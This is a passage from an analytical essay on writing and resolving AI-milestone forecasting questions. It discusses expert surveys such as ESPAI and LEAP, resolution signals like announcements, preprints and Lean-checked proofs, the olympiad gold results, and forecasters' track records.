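FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* reports that agents also struggle to establish that something did not happen. For most milestones, the correct answer is "not yet" for years. A famous achievement would turn up in any search, but an agent might miss a result buried in a technical report and wrongly resolve the question as no. Using a company's model to decide whether that company's AI has reached a milestone also creates an obvious conflict of interest.

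Metaculus (2023) has a question on when AI will resolve its yes-or-no questions. The answer for 2025 was no, and forecasters give a 70% chance of a yes for 2030. For now, models are probably most useful for collecting the evidence that human judges vote on. In a case like the AI-designed patents, collecting the evidence would be most of the work.

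## Reading expert surveys as an indicator

In an expert survey, researchers say when they expect AI to reach a milestone, whereas the judges on an expert panel assess what AI has already done. Readers treat the expected date, or how it changes from one survey to the next, as a sign of how close the milestone is.

### ESPAI and LEAP

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the 2024 round, lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

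Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 rounds in detail in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For 2023, they collected the names of about 21,800 researchers who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. They offered $50 for completing the survey, which took a median of 16 minutes. Each respondent saw a random part of the survey, so each of the 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, got about 250 estimates.

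The survey asks when a task will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. This avoids the Othello problem, and Angry Birds is on the list. But the answers are hard to check. A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of the results pointed out that such a forecast can be proved too late but not too early. A demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the absence of one may only mean that no lab has tried.

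LEAP, as Tetlock and Karger describe it, repeatedly surveys the same 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, along with a sample of the public, and pays for accuracy on some questions. It can pay for accuracy because many of its questions, like the one on FrontierMath, have a date and resolution criteria. ESPAI pays respondents $50 regardless of their answers.

Asking the same people each time also makes changes of opinion easier to detect. Suppose answers vary between experts with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and each expert's answers in two surveys have a correlation of 0.8. (Both figures are invented.) If two surveys each ask 339 different people, the standard error of the change in the average is 25 × √(2/339), or 1.9 points. If they ask the same 339, the error is multiplied by √(1 − 0.8), which reduces it to 0.9 points. ESPAI would need five times as many respondents to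 match that. But people who forecast AI every month may gradually stop resembling the experts who don't.

### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

ESPAI asks about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents get three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say in how many years the milestone will be that likely to have happened. The other half get three time spans and say how likely the milestone is within each. Someone with settled beliefs would give answers that fit the same probability curve either way.

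The table shows the 2023 median answers reported in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) means that, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply.

| What respondents had to estimate | HLMI | FAOL |
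|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

(The last row mixes 40 and 50 years because of a slip in an earlier survey, which AI Impacts kept for consistency.)

The first group, which named a year for each probability, gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. The second group, which gave probabilities for fixed years, had a median of 30% at 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40. After fitting curves to all the answers, Grace and colleagues got 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. Fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the gap is not a fluke of one sample. One possible reason is that people who have no idea what will happen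 within 40 years can enter 50%, while people asked to name a year must commit to one.

Some respondents struggled with the format. Grace and colleagues had to discard 555 answers, from 206 people, that gave a milestone a lower probability of being reached by a later year than by an earlier one.

### Tasks or occupations

The gap between the table's two columns is much bigger. With both framings combined, the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, a difference of 69 years. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

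Logically, FAOL should come no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do the tasks that make up any occupation. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts had assigned respondents at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they mention two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before estimating a date for FAOL, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for that too. The second difference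 probably matters more, because someone who has just given a date for one of the last occupations is unlikely to give an earlier date for all of them.

A reader who sees only one of the two dates won't know how much the forecast depends on the question's wording. Adamczewski looked at 20 works citing the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Even a careful review like *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which reports the 69-year gap, describes HLMI as carrying out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That standard is far easier to meet than the one ESPAI's respondents saw, so the gap looks more reasonable than it is.

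### From three answers to one curve

The survey's 2047 date is the year when the respondents' average probability reaches 50%, not a year that any of them named. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three pairs, then averaged the probabilities from these curves for each year.

Averaging the years would be misleading because some respondents answered "never", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years, and a few such answers dominate the mean. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

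Averaging respondents' probabilities can give a different forecast from taking the median. Suppose five researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2050 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 80% and 95%. The mean is 38%, but the median is 10%. If they put the chance by 2100 at 10%, 70%, 90%, 99% and 100%, the mean (74%) is below the median (90%). Adamczewski found the same pattern throughout the 2023 data, with the mean above the median in the early years and below it in the late ones. If a fifth of respondents think a milestone will never happen, the mean can't rise above 80%, however certain everyone else is.

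Adamczewski reanalysed the answers by taking the median, fitting curves flexible enough to pass through all three points, and pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight on each.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

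(The second row is Adamczewski's recalculation, which differs slightly from the published 2116.)

The flexible curves made very little difference. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't match three points, and some individual fits were terrible. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Most fits were acceptable, though, and the errors barely affected the total.

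The pooling and the median account for nearly all of the change, and both are debatable. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and moderate confidence in the pooling. The pooling also gives the two question groups equal weight. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so counting every respondent equally would bring the pooled date forward. The 2073 date is a compromise between two groups who gave incompatible answers to nearly the same question, rather than a better estimate of when AI will do everything.

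### The 13-year shift

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved from 2164 to 2116. The HLMI date had hardly moved in the previous six years. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* described the forecast as eight years shorter than in 2016, but this referred to the time remaining, which fell from 45 years to 37, and six of those eight years had passed between the surveys.

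Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the 13-year drop. Grace and colleagues tested the half of the sample that was given fixed probabilities and asked for the number of years, excluding the most extreme answers. In that group, the average predicted wait for high-level machine intelligence fell by 12.5 years, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years.

The sample changed from half of the authors from two conferences in 2022 to all reachable authors from six venues in 2023. But within the 2023 survey, HLMI forecasts from the two original conferences and from the new venues differed by only about three months. FAOL forecasts differed by about six years, far less than the 48-year change between the surveys. A much larger share of respondents also finished the survey in 2023 (95%, against 73% in 2022). That probably matters little here, because about 62% of respondents gave a usable answer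 on HLMI in each round.

Researchers' opinions do seem to have changed. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which would be a sensible reason to revise a forecast. The narrower questions only partly fit this explanation. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, forecasts for 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, for an average shift of one year, although forecasts had less room to move for tasks that most people expected within a decade. Compared with 2016, forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later, even though researchers had come to expect AI that could do everything sooner.

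Even a real change of opinion may not make a forecast more accurate, because publicity can move forecasts as easily as evidence can. Repeated movement in one direction is also a bad sign. If anyone can predict that next year's date will be earlier, respondents should already have given the earlier date. The title of AI Impacts' report on the 2024 round ends with "sooner than we thought". Grace and colleagues also mention that the Metaculus forecast for general AI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. This suggests that people were updating too slowly, though the forecasts share so much evidence that they hardly count as separate cases.

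Survey answers also go out of date quickly. The journal version of the 2023 results appeared in October 2025, two years after people answered. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts were saying superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected forecasts that people revised after a METR report, including one from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030. These forecasts come from people who chose to speak up, and Mowshowitz notes that there are many sceptics, so they can't replace a new survey. They do show that a date from 2023 is a poor guide to what experts think now.

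Comparing different surveys is riskier still. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. Opinion may well have shifted, but the questions are too different for a comparison to measure the change.

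### The people who don't answer

About 15% of the researchers with working email addresses took the 2023 survey. A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement argued that this was too few to support conclusions about AI researchers in general, especially if people unconcerned about AI risk had chosen not to respond. The commenter noted that some leading medical journals ask for response rates of at least 60%.

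Critics of low response rates are right about the worst case. If 15% of those invited respond and half of them hold some view, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7.5% (if no non-respondent holds it) to 92.5% (if all of them do). But even a 60% response rate would leave a range from 30% to 70%. Any survey with many non-respondents depends on some assumption about them, so it is more useful to ask how much they are likely to differ from respondents.

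AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the people who responded are not very different from those who didn't. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have decided whether to take part based on their views about risk. Hardly anyone left after seeing the questions. The response rate was also normal for this type of survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but led AI Impacts to expect about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people, and a comparable survey of AI researchers got 4%. This last argument is the weakest, because a survey can have a normal response rate and still be heavily biased.

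Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents, which is a concern if industry researchers know of unpublished progress. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others and made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question. Correcting for the lower response rate would raise their share to about 46% and make the average date earlier by less than a year.

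Such checks cover only traits that somebody can look up. The opinions of non-respondents remain unknown, and when people know the topic, their opinions can strongly affect whether they take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at an event on AI risk answered a version of an ESPAI question about human extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was around 50%, compared with 5% among ESPAI's researchers. The wording and date also differed, but an audience that had chosen to hear about the risk would not be typical.

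One of the survey's defenders in the comments estimated how much response bias could have affected the results. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If such people had been three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 18%. The defender thought even a twofold difference would be surprising.

LEAP's results, however, suggest that uneven participation need not distort a survey much, at least when the invitation is less vague. Tetlock and Karger found that people tied to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, were 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, making them about 2.4 times as likely as other invitees to take part. But reweighting the answers to match the invitees changed the results little.

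Reweighting takes the share of respondents tied to the movement from 28% back to 14%, so it moves an average by 14% of the difference between that group and everyone else. If people tied to the movement gave a milestone 60% on average and everyone else gave it 40%, the overall average would fall from 45.6% to 42.8%. This is reassuring about one known imbalance, but reweighting can't correct for unrecorded reasons for responding, such as a private conviction that AI is about to change everything.

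The critic suggested paying a smaller sample more, but Grace replied that AI Impacts had tried offering $100, which had, if anything, lowered the response rate. The money might be better spent on phoning 200 randomly chosen non-respondents until most have answered two or three questions, then comparing their forecast dates with the original respondents'.

Non-response biases comparisons between survey rounds less than it biases the forecasts in any one round. If the same kinds of people decline to respond each time, the forecast dates may be wrong while the change between them is roughly right. Framing effects also distort the change less when the questions stay identical. The 13-year shift from 2060 to 2047 is therefore more trustworthy than either date.

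### What a survey can stand for

An expert survey is good evidence of informed opinion, but the respondents are informed about AI research, not necessarily about when milestones will arrive. In 2023, only 7.6% of them said they had given a great deal of thought to when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive.

A survey can also measure disagreement, which the headline date does not show. In Adamczewski's pooled analysis, a quarter of experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Some of that spread comes from differences in question wording. Readers often miss the spread because the published graphs show a narrow band around the average, which reflects only how precisely the survey measured that average. Respondents may not realise how far apart they are. When asked about the timing of HLMI, 44% thought they disagreed "not much"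 with the typical AI researcher, and only 10% thought they disagreed a lot.

Finally, a survey records what people expected, so nobody can later claim to have seen an event coming. In 2023, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel around 2030 and to solve a long-standing mathematical problem about 20 years later. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in 2026. People disagree about how much human help it had, but either way, the result was a surprise compared with what the field had forecast.

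Surveys are still unsuitable for resolving questions about capability. ESPAI respondents estimate when AI will be able to do a task, and have no good way to report that it already can. AI Impacts kept all the 2016 tasks on the list, whether or not AI had since mastered them. The gamma distributions fitted to the answers cover only positive numbers of years, so they place every milestone in the future.

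The result would also depend too much on the method. Suppose a 2022 question had asked whether the next ESPAI would put human-level AI before 2050. The 2023 answers would have resolved it as yes using HLMI, but as no using FAOL or Adamczewski's pooled analysis. A question that is explicitly about expert opinion can avoid this by specifying the exact wording, framing, respondent group and aggregation method. It would then resolve unambiguously, and a yes would mean that researchers had changed their minds.

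## Using publications, conference talks and announcements

Published or announced results often change researchers' minds, and forecasting questions can be about whether a particular publication or announcement will happen. Such questions are easy to write and usually easy to resolve. A positive resolution is better evidence about AI if the result had to be checked first. A journal paper has to pass peer review, whereas a company can announce a result that no outsider has checked.

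### What stands behind each signal

| Signal | Speed | Check behind it | Who can trigger it at will | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company announcement or keynote | Days | Whatever the company chose to do | The company | Results the company keeps to itself |
| Conference's choice of keynote | Months or years | The organisers' opinion of the speaker | The organisers | Anything that happens after they set the programme |
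| Preprint | Days | Hardly any | Any author | Work that nobody writes up |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Months or years | A few referees' reading | Nobody alone | Work that companies never submit |
| Official competition result | Days, but often only once a year | Independent graders | Nobody, though a company can stay away | Progress between contests |
| Machine-checked proof | About a day, once the code exists | Every logical step | Anyone with a valid proof | Human help, importance, and most work outside mathematics and software |

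Both of the 2026 Millennium proofs became public within four days of being finished. OpenAI's agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, and the company announced it on 8 September. According to the timeline in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge and Claude proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original, on 16 November. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November.

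Neither company had to be so quick. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge had discussed the timing with Anthropic's leadership. If a company withholds a result for six months, a question that closes in the meantime resolves as no, even though the company's staff know the milestone was reached. The prize market on Solflare bars anyone with material non-public information from trading, which protects the other traders but doesn't make the announcement date more informative.

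A criterion based on preprints is just as fast and even easier to meet. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page, human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo that attempted to prove the same theorem. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it, and Masullo says it is far from ready. Both releases would have met a criterion that required only a public manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis.

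An executive's statement that AI will soon do something is a forecast, so it shouldn't be used to resolve a forecasting question. This holds even if company leaders' forecasts have been only a little too optimistic lately, as Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

### Conference talks

A talk is a convenient trigger because it is public and has a date, but it is weak evidence of a capability. Nobody referees what a speaker says on stage, and a company demonstrating a product can pick the one example that works. A keynote invitation is harder to arrange, but organisers choose speakers months ahead, partly for their fame and partly to balance the programme.

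When a forecast question depends on a conference talk, the conference schedule can affect when it resolves more than the mathematics does. The International Congress of Mathematicians met in Philadelphia in July 2026, less than seven weeks before the Navier–Stokes announcement. It meets every four years, so a question that required a plenary lecture there on an AI proof couldn't resolve as yes before 2030.

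Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) makes better use of talks. When the institute decides whether mathematicians generally accept a solution, the rules allow it to consider the number and quality of conferences that discuss the solution, as well as awards and publications by independent researchers. Talks by people who had no part in the work are evidence that others have studied it, unlike a talk by the author. A forecasting question could require three such talks at conferences with different organisers. It would resolve slowly, but no one person could make it resolve.

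### What "checked in Lean" covers

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. This check is far stricter than refereeing, but it applies only to the statement in the code, which may not be the statement the forecaster had in mind.

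In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained what to test before relying on AI-generated Lean code. Eight days later Alpöge's proof gave people a reason to do it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through four checks, which volunteers completed in about a day:

1. The formal statement has to be the right one. Experts had already vetted the version of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
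2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output.
3. It has to prove that particular statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. The proof must not exploit a bug in Lean. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted an exported copy that hidden malicious code couldn't affect.

The last check has become more important. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel, the small program that every proof has to pass, and in other checkers, because AI models had become very good at finding them. Breitner hasn't seen an AI agent exploit one of these bugs without being told to, but still built a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. The volunteers used it on the Riemann proof.

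Most releases don't get this treatment. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and a month later nobody had run the tests on them systematically. theHigherGeometer (2026), on the social network Mastodon, quotes Buzzard's count that in about 38 of 290 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4, and OpenAI had never said otherwise. In roughly 13% of these cases, a forecasting question that resolves on "a proof with Lean code" would resolve positively although Lean hadn't checked the main theorem.

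The papers without code have held up fairly well so far. Three of roughly 400 were retracted because of a sign error, though errors in the others may take longer to find.

### Gold at the 2025 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42. Three former medallists had marked its answers. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini, whose answers the olympiad's own coordinators had marked.

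The threshold for gold was 35 points, so one lost point would have turned either result into a silver, and it mattered who did the marking. A forecasting question that accepted company announcements could resolve on 19 July, and one that required official grading could resolve on 21 July. If OpenAI had been the only company to try, the stricter question might have resolved as no, even with the same solutions.

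Official graders can't tell from a proof how much computing went into it, whether a person helped, or when the developer built the system. The question of when a system was built caused a long argument under the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market grew out of a disagreement between the AI researchers Paul Christiano, who had put the chance at about 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had put it at 16% or more. It would resolve as yes if either of them acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

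Early in 2025 a trader called AdamK suggested testing OpenAI's latest models on the 2024 problems. If one earned gold, and OpenAI confirmed that the model had never seen those problems, AdamK thought the market should resolve as yes without waiting for July. Another trader, Eric Neyman, replied that Christiano had written "an AI built before the IMO". Neyman said the two readings would give opposite answers if a new model earned gold on the 2024 problems but no model built before the 2025 olympiad earned gold on the 2025 problems. Christiano said he would judge only the 2025 contest.

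I think most question-writers would agree that he was right to exclude past papers, and for a better reason than the wording. A model built after a contest may have the solutions in its training data, and outsiders would have to trust the company that it didn't. Counting past papers would therefore have meant relying on a company announcement instead of an official result. The drawback is delay, since a system that becomes good enough in August can't be officially tested until the next July.

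The market resolved on 9 December, more than four months after the contest. The challenge that Christiano and Yudkowsky had discussed required developers to release the system as open source before the first day of the contest, which would have excluded both companies. Yudkowsky had already complained that this requirement was a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and had forecast the technical capability instead. A trader worried that Christiano or Yudkowsky might admit to losing by the letter of the bet but claim to have been right in spirit. A list of the conditions that counted, published when the market opened, would have removed that risk.

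### When a Millennium problem counts as solved

The two 2026 proofs are correct, but questions about them can resolve years apart.

| Event | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| AI and its users have the proof | 5 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Lean version is complete | 6 September 2026 | By 20 November 2026 |
| Public announcement | 8 September 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
| Earliest Clay award, if the first release counts as publication | September 2028 | November 2028 |
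| Earliest Clay award, if a journal publishes the proof in July 2027 | July 2029 | July 2029 |
| Clay award after a delay as long as Perelman's | Early 2034 | Early 2034 |

(The journal date is an assumption. Perelman waited more than seven years, as Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) also notes.)

The first three rows differ by days, which matters only if a question closes in between. Journal publication takes much longer, and several questions depend on it. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) accepts a proof or a disproof, so OpenAI's proof of breakdown is at least the right kind of result.

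Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* can resolve based on either a peer-reviewed paper or "an officially accepted CMI submission". Under its rules, the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) doesn't accept solutions submitted to it directly, so the market depends on journal publication.

For the Riemann hypothesis, it isn't obvious what a journal would publish. Torres reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which no referee will read. However, the prize rules let the institute relax its requirements on refereeing and editorial boards if experts it has chosen advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. If it did so for the Lean library, the two-year wait could start from the original release, which gives the November 2028 date in the table.

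"General acceptance" is harder to date. Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* requires it, along with a journal paper, but doesn't require recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Lean and Mathlib communities had "full confidence" in the Riemann proof after one day. The institute's December statement referred to "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", which could take years. Torres relays a journalist's prediction that mathematicians will probably accept the proof before anybody understands it. The market's wording doesn't settle which meaning applies, so the resolver has to choose.

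The same market requires that the AI be credited as "principal solver". Alpöge credits both himself and Claude. According to the European Mathematical Society, the Navier–Stokes paper has OpenAI as its author, which could mean the company's staff or its models. A resolver could defend a yes or a no for either proof.

An award from the institute avoids these arguments by leaving the decisions to one body. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the process as "deliberately unhurried". A committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, examines a solution before any award. But the rules allow the prize to go to one person or be divided among several solvers or their heirs, and the institute may withhold it if it can't decide who deserves the credit. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. An award may become less likely as an AI does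 more of the work alone, which is a drawback in an indicator of what AI can do alone.

For a question about AI's mathematical ability, the public release date is the best one to use, provided outsiders then confirm the Lean proof. Confirmation took a day for the Riemann hypothesis, and requiring it excludes drafts like Masullo's.

### Papers with an AI author

Kalshi's *Will a paper with AI as an author be published in 2025?* (2025) was a real-money market on whether NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences, would publish a paper that lists an AI as an author. Preprints didn't count. The market resolved to "no".

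Like LEAP's Millennium question for 2027, the question was nearly settled before forecasters saw it. Trading opened on 17 June, after the main submission deadlines for all three of that year's conferences, so the authors had already decided whose names to put on their papers.

The main problem is that author lists follow custom, which a longer deadline wouldn't fix. One of the two Millennium proofs has a company as its author, while Alpöge shares credit for the other with Claude by name. If conference authors' habits vary as much, a paper written by AI could have a corporate author, an AI author or only human authors, depending on who submitted it. A researcher could also make the question resolve yes by adding a chatbot's name to an ordinary paper as a joke, if the conference allowed it.

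The answer would tell us little about the milestone, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one of these conferences lists an AI author by the deadline if AI can do publishable research, and a 3% chance if it can't. Someone who starts out 30% confident in the milestone should drop to 28% after a no. A yes would raise that to 59%, but it would be less useful than this suggests because it would probably have come from a change in conventions about listing AI as an author.

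Metaculus' *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published* covers the same three conferences with a deadline of 2028, and forecasters at one point gave it a 63% chance. Some of them may be predicting that AI will improve, and others that conferences will relax their rules. A more informative question would be whether a conference will accept a paper whose authors declare that an AI system chose the method, ran the experiments and wrote the text. Authors could still exaggerate or conceal what the AI did, but the question would at least be about the AI's work.

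### Counting papers

Counting papers avoids arguments about any single paper, and the count can be very predictable. On a Metaculus question about Amazon's researchers, *How many papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference will have authors with* (MaxR, 2021), 16 forecasters expected 28.8 papers, and there were 26. The question closed at the end of 2022, almost a year before the conference.

An error of 2.8 is about as small as anyone could hope for, because if papers are accepted more or less independently, a count with an average of 28.8 has a standard deviation of about √28.8, or 5.4. One good result from 16 people is weak evidence about forecasters, but steady counts like this are easier to predict than a first achievement.

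The number of Amazon papers is almost no evidence of what AI can do. It depends on how many researchers Amazon employs, how often they submit, and how many papers the conference accepts. Suppose there is a 70% chance of more than 25 papers whether or not AI has reached some milestone. As an indicator of the milestone, "more than 25 papers" then has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. A forecaster who gave the milestone a 30% probability would still give it 30% however the question resolved, even after predicting the count perfectly.

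Counting papers that AI wrote would be more relevant, but a single company can now dominate the total. OpenAI's October release had 722 papers but 377 results, so counting papers instead of results nearly doubles its contribution. The total also depends on which week OpenAI chose to publish. A fixed list of problems, like the one in FrontierMath Erdős, limits both effects because extra papers on other subjects don't raise the score.

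### A "credible report" clause

Question-writers who don't want to depend on one source often ask only for a "credible report". The market on Solflare goes further by naming 23 sources, including *Science*, Reuters and Fox News. This settles which outlets count, but 16 of the 23 are news organisations, which could all repeat the same press release. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) came out on the day of OpenAI's announcement and included the caveat "if the result holds up to further scrutiny", so a resolver would still need to know who had checked the result.

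The following wording puts the weight on the check and lets the news coverage serve only as a way of finding it:

> This question resolves as yes if a credible report shows that an AI system achieved [the result], and the developer or user first made the result public by [the deadline]. A report is credible only if it meets all of these conditions.
>
> 1. It identifies the AI system and gives enough detail for an outside expert to check the result.
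> 2. At least one independent person or organisation has checked the result itself and published how. Anyone the developer employs, or paid for the check, is not independent, but graders appointed by a competition are. News articles, talks and social media posts do not count as independent checks.
> 3. For a machine-checked proof, independent checkers have confirmed that the formal statement matches [the named theorem], that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that at least two separately written proof-checking programs accept it.
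> 4. It states what people contributed. People may choose the problem and prompt the system, but may not supply [steps of the solution].
> 5. The independent check is published no later than 90 days after the deadline. A result that its authors or checkers withdraw before then does not count.

Under this clause, the Riemann proof would fail condition 4 because Alpöge supplied some of the ideas. Without that condition, it would count from 20 November. Google's olympiad result would pass condition 2, while OpenAI's would depend on whether the company had paid its three medallists. Ninety days is long enough to check a proof in Lean or mark a contest, but too short for most journals to review a paper, so a question about work that only referees can judge needs a longer wait.

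## What the track records show

Some forecasts about AI have now resolved and can be compared with what happened, but there are still few of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists this shortage among the field's main weaknesses, because without resolved forecasts nobody can check *calibration*, meaning whether events that a forecaster gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

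### The 2022 tournament

The broadest test so far is XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament. Its 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the Forecasting Research Institute gave the 169 participants incentives for accuracy and for persuading one another. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved. The table gives the probabilities that superforecasters and domain experts had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred, according to the institute.

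| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad question had a yes-or-no outcome, so its forecasts are the easiest to judge. A forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and one of 8.6% gets 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. Yudkowsky's 16% would have scored 0.71. The benchmark figures are harder to interpret, because even a good forecast gives each result a low probability when it is spread over many possible results. But the models did significantly better than participants had expected on all three benchmarks.

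Superforecasters did worse than experts on every row of the table, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant.

Forecasts about climate technology suggest that the AI experts' more accurate forecasts may not mean they understood their subject better. For 2024, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. People may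 just tend to expect a lot from the field they work in, and AI happened to progress quickly.

### Can people beat a trend line?

XPT's participants easily outperformed a sample of educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change in a quantity and one that extends its recent trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

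The institute points out that many of its questions suited these rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores change quickly, and a no-change forecast for FrontierMath made at the end of 2024 would have been badly wrong within months.

Extending a trend works better, but the answer depends on the scale. The best FrontierMath score was about 2% in November 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025. A straight line through those two points reaches about 65% by mid-September 2026. The same line drawn in log-odds reaches about 86%. The actual score that month was 94%, according to Todd, who says that overlooking this difference in scale was one of his own mistakes. (Some of the remaining gap may be due to Epoch AI's corrections to the answer key in June.)

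The choice of data points matters just as much. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 raised the reported record from 2% to about 25% in roughly a month. Extending that jump in log-odds would have given a forecast of more than 80% by February 2025. A trend line is a good baseline when it is based on many points, but the new benchmarks that people most want forecasts for have very few.

### Counting the milestones that arrived

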